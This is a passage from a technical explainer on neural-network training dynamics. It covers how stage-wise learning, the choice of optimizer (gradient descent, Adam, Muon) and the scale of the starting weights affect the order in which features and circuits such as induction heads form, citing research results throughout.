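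At the start of training, each product behaves like the two-weight network. If the weights start at a small scale α, a stage takes time proportional to ln(1/α), nearly all of it on a plateau. At most one new product becomes large at the end of each stage, so the rank of one head's combined key-query matrix, or of its combined value-output matrix, rises by at most one.

The first product to grow in an attention head has to be a value-output product. While all the value-output products are near zero, the head adds almost nothing to the output wherever it attends, so changes to its keys and queries barely affect the loss.

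The proof requires that only the attention weights are trained, that they start small, and that every operation in the network is smooth, which rules out ReLU units. It also assumes that one product always grows faster than the rest and makes further assumptions about the path of training, which Boix-Adserà and colleagues checked in experiments.

They then trained vision and language transformers without these restrictions and measured the change in the weights from their starting values. This change had low rank, and its rank rose during training. The weights themselves need not have had low rank, because their random starting values did not. The increase was easier to see in vision transformers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, than in those trained on the smaller CIFAR-10. A gradual rise in rank fits the theory, but separate steps would be stronger evidence, because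 many directions growing together at different speeds could also produce a gradual rise.

### When one step makes the next possible

In the exact solution for deep linear networks, the modes grow independently, so learning a strong mode does not help the network learn a weak one. In other tasks it has to learn one part before it can make progress on the next. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, studied inputs made up of d numbers, each +1 or −1 at random, with targets that depend on only a few of them. The network does not know which ones. Two of their targets are

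f₁ = z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄

f₂ = z₁z₂z₃z₄

f₂ is much harder to learn than f₁, even though its formula is shorter. In f₁, z₁ correlates with the target on its own, so the network learns it quickly. Once the network responds to z₁, the term z₁z₂ makes z₂ easier to find, and so on. In f₂, no set of one, two or three variables correlates with the target, so the network has to find all four together from a gradient signal of order d^(−3/2), or about 0.001 when d is 100.

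The leap of a target measures this difficulty. It is the largest number of new variables that any one term introduces, when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. The leap is 1 for f₁ and 4 for f₂. The number of training steps grows roughly as d^(leap − 1), but never more slowly than d. For d = 100, leaving out constants and logarithms, this gives 100 steps for f₁ and a million for f₂. Adding the term z₁z₂ to f₂ would reduce its leap to 2 and the estimate to 100 steps.

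The size of each leap also sets the length of the plateau before it. Abbe and colleagues trained a network with 300 hidden neurons on a sum of four terms, which were the products of the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 of 100 variables. The network learned the terms in that order, with a plateau before each of the longer ones.

The general rule is still a conjecture. Abbe and colleagues proved a version of it for two-layer networks with normally distributed inputs, assuming that the layers are trained one after the other and that later leaps are larger than earlier ones. If the rule holds, an early structure can compete with a later one by forming faster, and it can also be a precondition for the later one. Removing the easy terms from the training data could then delay the harder ones past the end of a run of ordinary length.

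The difficulty of finding f₂ also shows a limit of effective width as a measure of simplicity, because a network can need far more units to find a solution than to express it. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, point out that a product of k variables needs only about k neurons once the variables are known. To discover the variables from gradients with a fixed level of noise, a network needs much more varied neurons, and the variety needed increases with d if k is more than two.

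### Gated linear networks

Most of these results give the order or approximate length of the stages, but not the whole training curve of a nonlinear network. Gated deep linear networks, which Saxe and colleagues introduced in 2022, make such curves solvable in some cases. They consist of linear parts, with gates that switch some parts off for each input. If the gates are fixed in advance, each path through the network trains like a deep linear network on the examples for which it is open, with its own correlation matrix and modes. Paths that are open for the same example share its remaining error, so the path that learns fastest leaves less error for the others to reduce.

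A ReLU unit also works as a gate, because it passes on positive input and blocks the rest. Every ReLU network therefore has a gated linear counterpart with the same outputs throughout training. Finding the gates may require observing the ReLU network first, so the counterpart is useful only if a few gating patterns are enough. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis and colleagues found tasks that need only a few patterns.

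One task has four examples with three inputs each. The first two inputs are +1 or −1, and the target is +1 if they differ and −1 if they are the same. The third input is Δ times the target, so a network could also solve the task from that input alone. Jarvis and colleagues compared two gated networks, one with a path for each class and one with a path for each example.

The paths with the stronger mode learn faster. When we add the two examples of a class, their first two inputs cancel and leave only the third, so a path for a whole class has a strength proportional to 2Δ. A path for one example has a strength proportional to the length of its input, √(2 + Δ²). The two strengths are equal when Δ = √(2/3), or about 0.82. Above this value the class paths learn faster, and below it the example paths do.

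In simulations, a ReLU network with 128 hidden neurons closely followed the loss curve of whichever gated network learned faster. For values of Δ between 0 and about 0.82, it therefore learned a nonlinear solution that treated the four examples separately, although a linear solution existed. The network reached the solution it could learn faster, even when that solution was not the simpler one.

A larger task combined items with three contexts. Some properties of an item were correct in every context, and others in only one. Jarvis and colleagues proved that only one gated network matched the ReLU network's training on this task. Each of its context-specific paths was active in two of the three contexts, rather than only one, and produced some wrong outputs that other paths learned to cancel.

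The solution assumes that the weights line up with the modes of each path's data, and researchers have to find suitable gates for each new task. Where it applies, it can explain why a network shares paths between contexts, which looks inefficient in the finished network. A path open in two contexts learns from more examples than a path reserved for one, so sharing reduces the loss faster, even though the network then has to correct the errors that sharing causes.

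## How starting weights and optimizers change the order

The derivations so far assume that training starts from small weights, of similar size in each layer, and follows the gradient in very small steps. If the order of learning comes from these conditions, changing them should change the order. In linear networks, large or unbalanced starting weights can indeed make all the modes rise together, and Muon, an optimizer that some developers of large language models now use, can make the weakest mode finish first.

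### Lazy and rich training

In the lazy regime, a network fits its data while its internal features barely change, whereas in the rich regime they change substantially. Theorists tell the two apart with the neural tangent kernel, a table of how strongly a training step on one example changes the output for another. The error shrinks exponentially if this table stays fixed, as in a one-layer network, but the learning curves can be S-shaped if it changes, as in a deep linear network that starts from small weights.

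Large starting weights favour lazy training, because a change that is tiny relative to the weights is enough to fit the data. The balance between layers matters too. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solved the training equations for two-layer linear networks whose starting weights satisfy

W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ = λI

where I is the identity matrix. For a single mode, λ is b² − a², which gradient flow never changes. The solution assumes whitened inputs, but the starting weights need not line up with the modes of the data. If they do line up, each mode follows the earlier equation for unequal layers:

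τ du/dt = √(λ² + 4u²) (s − u)

The table gives the resulting half-learning times for modes of strength 3, 1 and 0.5, with u₀ = 0.001 and τ = 1.

| λ | Strength 3 | Strength 1 | Strength 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 3.45 | 6.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 1.81 | 2.88 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.069 |

At λ = 10 the stages disappear, although the data, the architecture and the final function are the same as at λ = 0. Large starting weights of equal size in both layers also remove the stages, because no mode then starts near zero. However, Zhang and colleagues saw stages with large starting weights of low rank, so size alone does not determine whether stages appear.

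The effect of λ is harder to predict outside this simple case. A linear network that narrows from input to output trains lazily if λ is large and positive, but if λ is large and negative, it starts lazily and then enters a rich phase. In nonlinear networks, unbalanced layers can produce either lazy or rich training, according to *Get rich quick* (2024).

"Rich" describes how a network trains, not how good its features are. *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning* (2024) trained a four-layer network on handwritten digits with the label encoded in each image. Rich training led the network to rely on only ten features, and it generalized worse than a lazily trained network that used all its features.

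### The same loss curve with different features

An exponential loss curve does not prove that a network's features stayed fixed. When a linear network has as many outputs as inputs, its loss curve depends on the size of λ but not on its sign. The features do depend on the sign. The solution gives these strengths for each layer after training with λ = 10:

| | Strength 3 | Strength 1 | Strength 0.5 |
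|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Second layer | 3.29 | 3.18 | 3.17 |

The second layer has hardly moved from its starting value of 3.16. The first layer started near zero, and its strengths are now almost proportional to those of the data's modes, so the hidden units' activity reflects the task. With λ = −10, the two rows are swapped. The hidden units then respond almost equally to all three modes, and only the output weights reflect the task.

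Dominé and colleagues call this the "semi-structured lazy" regime, and found that the hidden structure affects later learning. They trained networks on a hierarchy of living things, then taught them a new property of one item. The networks extended the property to related items if λ was zero or positive, but not if it was negative. Researchers therefore have to examine the layers as well as the loss to find out whether features changed.

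### How Muon evens out the growth

Gradient descent changes a weight matrix by a multiple of its gradient, so patterns with large singular values in the gradient grow faster. Muon keeps the patterns but sets all their singular values to approximately one. If the singular value decomposition of the gradient is G = USVᵀ, the update is proportional to UVᵀ. The full optimizer also averages recent gradients (momentum), but theorists usually leave that out.

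In the three-mode example, the gradient for the first layer has the singular value b(s − u) for each mode. If a and b both start at 0.032, these values are about 0.095, 0.032 and 0.016. The factor s gives the strongest mode its advantage, and the factor b, which is tiny at the start, causes the plateau. Muon replaces all three values with 1 and so removes both effects. While a mode is below its target,

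da/dt = db/dt = 1

Starting from almost zero, each mode therefore has strength u = t² until it reaches s.

| | Strength 3 | Strength 1 | Strength 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early growth rate, gradient flow | 6u | 2u | u |
| Early growth rate, Muon | 2√u | 2√u | 2√u |
| Time when learning ends, Muon | 1.73 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

All the modes grow at the same rate, so the weakest reaches its target first. In the earlier box with sides of 3, 1 and 0.5, training now runs from zero to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), then to (1, 1, 0.5), and then to the final corner at (3, 1, 0.5). It passes none of the saddle points in between, and the rank is three from the beginning.

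Rhee, Simon and Karkada (2026), in *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics*, found the same uniform growth. They also found that with finite steps and a constant learning rate, the weights keep jumping back and forth across the solution, because Muon's step does not shrink as the error shrinks. The weights converge only if the learning rate falls.

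### What the change of order does to the finished network

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, tested whether losing the order affects what a network learns to compute. One task used seven input domains and seven output domains. Each input domain had its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and the network had to produce the same four target vectors for every pair of domains. All the layers were linear, and every signal passed through one shared 64 × 64 layer. Training covered only 14 of the 49 pairs.

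Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is ordinary gradient descent on batches of examples, learned a solution that worked for all 49 pairs. Muon without momentum fitted the 14 training pairs just as well but failed on the others. The theory suggests why. Under gradient descent, a shared solution learns faster than separate ones, as in the gated networks, but Muon removes that advantage. The shared layer had a rank of about four after SGD and a much higher effective rank after Muon. (Effective rank counts singular values but gives less weight to small ones.)

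The researchers also trained a small transformer, with two layers of two attention heads each, to count around a cycle of eight numbers. They trained it on steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, then tested it on steps of −2. With SGD it did nearly as well on −2 as on 2. With Muon it did poorly, and with Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, it also seemed to miss the rule the steps share. In another run, they used a variant of Adam and switched on the weights gradually, one head after another. This network did better on the unseen step, though success depended heavily on the learning rate. Presenting the steps in a gradual order did not help with Muon. These runs are the most direct evidence that the order in which parts become active can affect the result, as well as the choice of optimizer.

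However, SGD's advantage disappeared when Dragutinović and colleagues added any of three features typical of language models: cross-entropy loss in place of squared error, layer normalization, or fully connected layers.

### Adam and the choice between features

Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients, so weights with small gradients move about as fast as weights with large ones. Its simplest version, sign descent, uses only the sign of each gradient. If each mode depends on its own weights, sign descent gives the same t² growth as Muon. But a mode is usually spread over many weights, and nobody has a comparable formula for Adam.

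In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore asked instead which features a two-layer ReLU network uses. In their data, one class formed a single cluster on the left, and the other formed two clusters on the right, one above the other. The best boundary between the classes is bent. They proved that gradient flow turns every neuron towards the horizontal axis, which produces a straight boundary. Under sign descent, neurons for the right-hand class move equally far horizontally and vertically at each step, so they end up on the two diagonals and the boundary bends. The proof assumes unlimited data, fixed output weights and a simplified loss, but Adam also learned a bent boundary in experiments without these assumptions.

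The same difference appeared with images. In one task, zeros had a red patch in the corner, and ones and twos had a green patch. When the researchers swapped the colours at test time, accuracy was 66.6% with SGD and 86% with Adam. In another task, each image combined a photograph of a car or truck, which always matched the label, with a handwritten digit, which matched it 95% of the time. Accuracy on the hardest group of images was 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam. Retraining only the last layer raised it to 71.0% with SGD and 84.7% with Adam, so the SGD network had already learned a good deal about vehicles but was not using it to classify the images.

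Whether SGD prefers a misleading shortcut depends on how strong the shortcut is. Dragutinović and colleagues gave each digit its own pixel, varied its brightness, and then tested the networks on digits without the pixel. SGD did better than Muon or Adam when the pixel was faint, because it relied mainly on the shape of the digit, but worse when the pixel was bright. This fits the idea that gradient descent learns the stronger feature first, whether or not that feature is the useful one. The connection to singular modes is still an analogy, since neither group measured the modes of a nonlinear network.

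### Noise and finite steps

*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that deep linear networks still learned modes from strongest to weakest when trained on batches, though the noise slowed them down. The noise along each mode peaked before the network had fully learned that mode, then faded.

Noise matters much more for Muon, which ignores the size of a gradient, because noise makes the average step depend on that size again. For example, suppose each step is +1 or -1, matching the sign of the measured gradient. If the true gradient is 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the sign is positive about 54% of the time, so the average step is 0.08. With a true gradient of 0.2, the average step is 0.16, so it grows roughly in proportion to the gradient.

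Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, used this effect to derive the average growth of a mode under Muon with strong noise. Up to a change of time scale, it is

du/dt = √u (s − u)

From u₀ = 0.001, modes of strength 3, 1 and 0.5 now reach half strength at times in the ratio 1 : 1.7 : 2.4. Stronger modes again come first, but the times are closer together than under gradient flow, where the ratio is 1 : 2.6 : 4.7. In simulations of a linear network, Muon learned the modes together when it used all the data at each step, and one after another when it used small batches.

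Finite steps also weaken the influence of the starting weights. In the two-weight network, one step of size η no longer preserves a² − b² but changes it to

(a² − b²)(1 − η²r²)

where r is proportional to the remaining error. The imbalance shrinks slowly because η is squared. Weight decay of strength λ_d removes it faster, at a rate proportional to ηλ_d.

In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026), the researchers tested this on ResNet-9, a small convolutional network that they trained on CIFAR-10. They varied the scale of the starting weights from 0.1 to 2.5 and measured the gap between the best and worst average test accuracy. With batches of 128, the gaps were:

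| Training | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 26.5 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 8.1 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, with strong weight decay | 0.3 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 4.3 |
| Muon, learning rate 0.001 | 4.0 |

Every SGD network in the first row fitted at least 99.5% of its training data, and extending training from 300 to 5,000 epochs left the gap almost unchanged. A standard, well-tuned recipe with momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images eliminated the gap. Das and colleagues measured accuracy, not the order of learning, so the starting scale could still have affected the early stages of training even when it no longer affected final accuracy.

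### How far language models meet the assumptions

Large language models meet none of these assumptions. Engineers usually choose starting weights that keep signals at a similar size from layer to layer. These weights are far larger than the scales of a millionth used in many of the experiments, and they are not necessarily close to a saddle point.

Normalization layers, which rescale activity to a standard size, change the effect of small starting weights. If a normalization layer directly follows a weight matrix, halving all the matrix's weights leaves the normalized output the same and doubles the gradient, so small weights do not cause the usual plateau. But most language models normalize the input to each attention layer rather than its output, so the product of a head's value and output weights can still be nearly zero, as the theory of gradual rank increase requires.

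Learning rates usually rise at the start of training and fall later. Under gradient flow, a schedule changes when each mode appears but not their order, because a mode's progress depends on the sum of the step sizes so far. With Muon, a falling learning rate also stops the oscillation that Rhee and colleagues described, so the loss can drop without any new structure forming.

The optimizer is the most serious difference, since most developers use Adam or Muon. Jacobs and Burkholz made the best measurements of its effect in a language model, using Muon to train a 162-million-parameter model on 3.2 billion tokens. Making the batch four times larger raised the total effective rank of the finished weights by 0.6%, or by 0.3% when they raised the learning rate in proportion. In a small vision transformer, the effective rank of the combined key-query matrices rose by about 42% across the range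 of batch sizes. Both results are in the direction the theory predicts, but they describe finished weights, and the effect in the language model is very small.

It is still an extrapolation to claim that large language models learn strong patterns before weak ones for the same reason linear networks do. Dragutinović and colleagues did not test Muon at large scale, and Das and colleagues list language-model pretraining among the settings still to study. Testing the claim would require measuring the strengths of patterns in the text, then tracking how models that differ only in optimizer or batch size learn those patterns across checkpoints.

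## Derivations of how particular circuits form

Rank and effective width measure how complex a network's computation has become, but they don't identify a mechanism such as the induction head. Other derivations start with a circuit that researchers had already described in trained networks and work out how gradient descent builds it. These derivations use small models and artificial data, and most fix, merge or leave out some of the weights.

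### Why the first head looks one token back

An induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer that attends to the previous token. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) derives why training would produce that earlier head.

In their task, each sequence has its own table of probabilities for which symbol follows which, so the model has to estimate the table from the sequence itself. A hidden graph, which is the same for every sequence, gives most positions a "parent", the earlier position that the symbol depends on. If each position's parent is the position just before it, an induction head can solve the task by averaging over the symbols that followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol.

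Nichani and colleagues proved that the first layer's attention grows fastest towards the parent. Attention to a symbol grows at a rate set by its mutual information with the current symbol, which measures how much knowing one helps predict the other. A more distant symbol affects the current one only through the parent, so it is less useful for prediction.

For example, take sequences of two symbols. In half of them, each symbol repeats the previous one 90% of the time, and in the other half it differs from the previous one 90% of the time. The formula for the gradient then gives these values:

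| Positions back | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push towards attending there | 0.64 | 0 | 0.41 | 0 |

The zeros arise because attending two or four positions back helps in the repeating sequences and does equal harm in the alternating ones.

For the proof, Nichani and colleagues used two attention layers with one head each. Each layer appended its output to the vector at each position instead of adding it, so that different pieces of information could not overlap. They also fixed the output weights and most of the attention weights, and finished training the first layer before starting on the second. In experiments without the fixed weights or the layer-by-layer training, the same weights grew. The first layer also learned other graphs when they changed the data.

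The resulting circuit has the same two steps as the one Olsson and colleagues described, but it averages over all earlier matches. Ablation can show that an induction head needs a previous-token head. The derivation also shows that this head looks one token back because the nearest token is the most informative one in this data. Training with a different graph would have produced a different first head.

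The researchers chose the order in which the layers learned, so the proof does not show which would learn first in ordinary training. The first layer could learn only because they had given the second a small useful strength at the start, since the first layer's gradient is proportional to that strength.

### An induction head in 19 numbers

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues trained all the layers together. Their model receives N item-label pairs, followed by one of the items again, and has to output that item's label. The items and labels are new random vectors in every sequence, so memorising them doesn't help. Each item also carries a random position vector, and its label carries a rearranged copy of that vector. The first layer can use these position vectors to connect the item and its label.

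Their transformer has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a linear output layer. Each attention layer appends its output to its input, as in the work by Nichani and colleagues. The model has no value weights, and each head uses a single matrix in place of separate key and query weights. If the vectors have D entries, the model has 28D² weights, or 28,672 when D is 32.

Muşat and colleagues proved that 19 numbers describe all of these weights throughout training, whatever the values of D and N. The proof uses the symmetry of the data. Rotating all the items and labels together leaves the distribution of sequences unchanged, so the average gradient must also stay the same. Flipping the sign of one coordinate then forces the off-diagonal entries to be zero, and swapping two coordinates forces the diagonal entries to be equal. Each block of weights that acts on items and labels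 is therefore a single number times the identity matrix. A similar argument leaves two numbers for each block that acts on positions. Nine blocks act on items and labels, five act on positions and the rest are zero, which gives 9 + 5 × 2 = 19 numbers. The weights start at zero, which fits this pattern, and every update preserves it, so they never leave this 19-dimensional invariant manifold.

In experiments, only three of the 19 numbers became large:

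| Number | Layer | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| α | First attention layer | Each label attends to the item before it. |
| β | Second attention layer | The query attends to the label whose record contains the same item. |
| γ | Output layer | The model outputs the label it has retrieved. |

These are the three steps of an induction head. The loss fell as they grew, and the head formed slightly sooner when the researchers held the other 16 at zero.

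### Why the head forms from back to front

Muşat and colleagues then derived equations for the three numbers alone. When the context is long, and until the head is nearly complete, these are approximately

dγ/dt = (1 − γ)/N

dβ/dt = γe^α / (2N²)

dα/dt = β · dβ/dt

The output layer learns first. Untrained attention averages over everything in the context, and the correct label makes up 1/(2N) of that average, so outputting the average is slightly better than outputting zero. γ gets halfway to 1 after a time of about 0.7N, but this barely changes the loss, which falls from 1 to about 0.97 with 16 pairs.

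The second attention layer learns next. The untrained first layer also averages, so the record at each label already contains a faint trace of the item before it. The query can start to match that trace. The signal is weak because both the trace and the correct label's share of the output are proportional to 1/N, so β needs a time proportional to N².

The first attention layer forms last because the equation for α contains β as a factor, so a clearer record does not help until the second layer uses it.

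Solving the equations with γ = 1 gives α = β²/2 and the following values for a very long context:

| Time, in units of N² | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 1.28 | 2.03 | 3.0 |
| α | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 2.06 | 4.5 |

For most of this time the loss stays on its plateau. As in the network with two weights, each layer's growth speeds up the other's. In this approximation both numbers become infinite at about 2.51N², but in the full equations growth slows as the error shrinks.

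This answers, for one small model, the earlier question of how usefulness could cause the first half of an induction circuit to begin forming before anything reads its output. An untrained head already leaves a weak record by accident. Once the second layer learns to read that record, training improves it in the first layer, because a better record now lowers the loss.

Ablating parts of the finished model could not reveal this order, because setting any one of the three numbers to zero disables the head. In this derivation, the parts form in the reverse of the order in which information passes through them, so guessing from the information flow would also give the wrong order.

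The other new prediction is how long the head takes to form, which should increase about a hundredfold when the context has ten times as many pairs. Muşat and colleagues suggest that natural text may shorten the delay because words tend to recur in clusters, which brings the relevant earlier occurrence closer, but they did not test this.

Their evidence combines proofs and measurements:

| Claim | Support |
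|---|---|
| 19 numbers describe the weights throughout training. | Proved for weights that start at zero, symmetric data, and gradients averaged over all possible sequences |
| Training on batches gives nearly the same structure. | Measured |
| Three of the numbers grow, and these three are enough. | Measured |
| γ, β and α reach ½ in that order, and the head takes a time proportional to N². | Proved if only these three can change, all the vectors are at right angles, and the query always matches the last pair |
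| Formation times follow the N² rule. | Measured in simulations with the same restrictions |

The researchers also trained an ordinary attention-only transformer, with separate key, query and value weights, on eight pairs. Its weights showed the same three patterns. This supports the match between the derived circuit and the known one, although the evidence comes from inspecting the weights of a small model. Testing whether the same order occurs in language models would require checkpoints from their training.

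Merging the key and query weights may affect the timing. A merged matrix can start growing from zero, but separate key and query weights cannot, because each one's gradient has the other as a factor. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) proves for another simplified transformer that key and query weights stay tiny through the first stage of training while other weights grow. *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (2025) also describes a long period in which these weights stay small before they approach low rank. Both results are consistent with attention patterns forming late, but neither shows that the N² rule holds when the weights are separate.

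### Regression in context, with merged or separate weights

*Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) shows how merging affects a different circuit. Each sequence in the task contains N examples of a linear rule, y = w·x, followed by a new x for which the model has to predict y. The rule w differs between sequences, so the model has to infer it from the examples.

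The model is one layer of linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. Its prediction is a sum over heads:

ŷ = Σ vᵢ cᵀUᵢx

Here x is the new input, vᵢ is the value weight of head i, and Uᵢ is its combined key-query matrix. The vector c is the average of y times x over the examples. If the inputs vary equally in all directions and the context is long, c is close to w, and the identity matrix is the right choice for the sum of the vᵢUᵢ. Otherwise the sum has to correct for the directions in which the inputs vary more.

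With merged weights, each Uᵢ is a single matrix that training changes directly. The model is then equivalent to a two-layer, single-output linear network whose inputs are products of the entries of c and x. The gradient is zero only when all the weights are zero or the model has reached the best solution. When training starts from small weights, the loss therefore plateaus once and then drops once.

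With separate weights of rank one, Uᵢ is kᵢqᵢᵀ, where kᵢ and qᵢ are the head's key and query vectors. The heads then grow one after another, as in the linear attention models described earlier, and each learns one direction of the inputs. For inputs with D dimensions, the gradient is zero at 2^D solutions, one for each set of directions the model might have learned. Training from small weights passes near only D + 1 of them, as the model learns the directions in order from most variance to least.

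In one simulation the inputs had variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 along four directions, and there were 31 examples in each context. The formulas give:

| Direction learned | Variance | Relative time to learn from the same small start | Loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.00 |
| First | 0.4 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Second | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.38 |
| Third | 0.2 | 4 | 0.21 |
| Fourth | 0.1 | 16 | 0.14 |

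The simulated plateaus matched these losses well. The times follow because a head takes time proportional to 1/λ² to learn a direction with variance λ.

After m drops, the model approximately performs principal component regression, which fits the examples using only the m directions of greatest variance. By the end it uses all the directions, which amounts to ordinary least squares. The merged model reaches the same final solution without passing through the simpler versions.

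Real attention heads have key and query matrices of rank higher than one. In simulations with eight input directions, rank-one heads produced eight plateaus, rank-two heads produced four clear ones, and rank-four heads produced two. All the key-query pairs in a head share one value weight, so once the first pair has made that weight large, the others grow quickly. The number of visible stages can therefore depend on how engineers divide the weights among heads, even when the task and the final solution stay the same.

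Zhang and colleagues proved where the gradient is zero and that the merged model is equivalent to a linear network. For the separate model, they assumed a form for the weights in each stage, based partly on simulations, and reduced each stage to one equation. The numerical solutions closely matched training. They chose a task in which memorisation could not help, so learning from the context was the only useful strategy. In simulations with the softmax added back, the loss still dropped once with merged weights and several times with separate ones.

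The link to ablation is weaker here than for induction heads, because nobody had first isolated this circuit in a language model. The account of the finished mechanism came mainly from theory. For example, Ahn and colleagues showed, as Nichani and colleagues summarise it, that the best single layer of linear attention performs one step of an adjusted form of gradient descent on the examples. Zhang and colleagues derived a solution of the same form. Removing heads from the finished rank-one model could reveal that each handles a different direction, but not that the model had once done principal component regression, or that merging two matrices would have removed the stages.

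The order also depends on the optimizer. When Dragutinović and colleagues applied an idealised version of Muon to the same model, all the heads learned at the same time. The starting weights matter too. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) analyses linear attention whose key and query matrices start proportional to the identity. Their directions then stay fixed, and training changes only how strongly the model uses each one.

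### Alternating gradient flows

In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) modeled the pattern of plateaus and drops in two-layer networks as an algorithm. It treats a neuron, or an attention head in its place, as dormant while its weights are too small to affect the output, and as active afterwards.

1. Start with every neuron dormant.
2. Let each dormant neuron turn towards the direction in which its output correlates most strongly with the remaining error. Kunin and colleagues call this correlation the neuron's utility.
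3. Let each dormant neuron grow at a rate that depends on its utility. The first to reach a threshold size becomes active.
4. Run gradient flow on the active neurons alone until the loss stops falling. If one of them shrinks back to zero, it becomes dormant again.
5. Calculate the new remaining error and return to step 2, unless no dormant neurons are left or the network has reached a minimum.

Steps 2 and 3 describe a plateau, and step 4 describes a drop. Separating them is reasonable because a very small neuron changes direction much faster than it changes the output. The algorithm resembles greedy low-rank learning, but it also tracks how far each dormant neuron has grown, so it predicts when each drop will happen.

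Kunin and colleagues proved that the algorithm matches gradient flow exactly in one case, diagonal linear networks whose starting weights approach zero. In these networks, each input has its own pair of weights. For ordinary two-layer linear networks, the algorithm reduces to greedy low-rank learning, but the match with gradient flow is a conjecture. For linear attention, the algorithm reproduces the stages that Zhang and colleagues found.

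### The order of Fourier features in modular addition

Kunin and colleagues used the algorithm to explain how networks learn modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock: with 12 hours, 9 + 5 = 2. Nanda and colleagues, among others, had already reverse-engineered small networks trained on such tasks. The networks represent a number a by the angle 2πka/p, where p is the number of hours and k is a whole number called the frequency. They add two numbers by adding their angles, and full turns make no difference to the result. A Fourier feature is a wave of one such frequency in a neuron's weights.

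Kunin and colleagues changed the usual task slightly. They represented the number a by a fixed pattern of p values, shifted by a places, and the network had to output the pattern shifted by a + b places. Any such pattern is a sum of waves with different frequencies, each with a coefficient that measures its size. The algorithm predicts that the network learns the waves in order from the largest coefficient to the smallest.

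A dormant neuron's highest possible utility is proportional to the cube of the largest coefficient not yet learned. Each drop in the loss is proportional to the square of the coefficient. In their experiment p was 20 and the pattern contained three waves, which gives a starting loss of 6.56 and the following stages:

| Frequency | Coefficient | Relative wait, for neurons of equal starting size | Loss afterwards |
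|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 64 | 0 |

The actual waits differ less than this, because dormant neurons keep growing while earlier features form. The 18-neuron network learned the three frequencies in the predicted order, and the simulated algorithm closely matched its training.

Kunin and colleagues proved that a dormant neuron has the highest utility when it carries only the strongest remaining frequency, and that six neurons are enough to learn one frequency fully. To analyse the drops in loss, they assumed that a group of neurons becomes active at once, although the algorithm activates them one by one. They also used squared error, neurons that square their input, and every possible pair of numbers as training data.

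The prediction about order does not apply to the task in the reverse-engineering studies, where each number had its own input unit. This corresponds to a pattern with a single nonzero value, in which all the waves have the same coefficient, so the data give no frequency an advantage.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, analysed this case. A neuron with random starting weights contains a mixture of all the frequencies. For each frequency, let a be its size in the neuron's input weights, b its size in the output weights, and D the mismatch between the positions of the two waves. Early in training,

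da/dt ≈ 2p·ab·cos D

db/dt ≈ p·a²·cos D

while D shrinks towards zero. Growth depends on the product of two sizes, so a small lead compounds, as it does between attention heads. The frequency that starts with larger weights and a better match takes over the neuron. He and colleagues proved this for frequencies that start at the same size, in which case the best-matched one wins. In their experiment with p = 23 and 512 neurons, every neuron ended up with one frequency, and all 11 possible frequencies were present.

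Neurons come to carry waves because of the data, and the starting weights determine which wave a particular neuron carries. Removing neurons from the finished network could show that some carry frequency 3, but not why they carry it instead of frequency 5.

As in the reverse-engineered networks, each neuron in the derived solution carries a single frequency, and the waves in its input and output weights line up. To test whether squaring was a fair substitute for ReLU, He and colleagues trained a network with ReLU units and then replaced them. Accuracy stayed at 100% with squaring but fell to about 4% with units that passed on their input unchanged. The finished circuit therefore uses a property that ReLU and squaring share. This does not establish that the two train in the same way, although a separate analysis of ReLU units gave similar early behaviour.

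Both derivations concern two-layer networks without attention, whereas some of the reverse-engineered networks were transformers. The reverse-engineering studies also often withheld some of the pairs for testing. When He and colleagues did this, their network first memorised its training pairs, with several frequencies still mixed in each neuron, and weight decay later removed the weaker frequencies. In that setting, the competition between frequencies is therefore only the first stage, and the final single-frequency neurons also depend on weight decay, which the equations above leave out.

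## What it shows when a circuit forms as the loss drops

Researchers can rarely derive when a circuit should form in a language model, so they look for it in training checkpoints. It often appears at about the same time as a new ability or a drop in the loss. This timing suggests that the two are connected, but it does not establish that the circuit caused the improvement. Induction heads are the best-known example of a circuit that forms as the loss drops.

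### The induction bump

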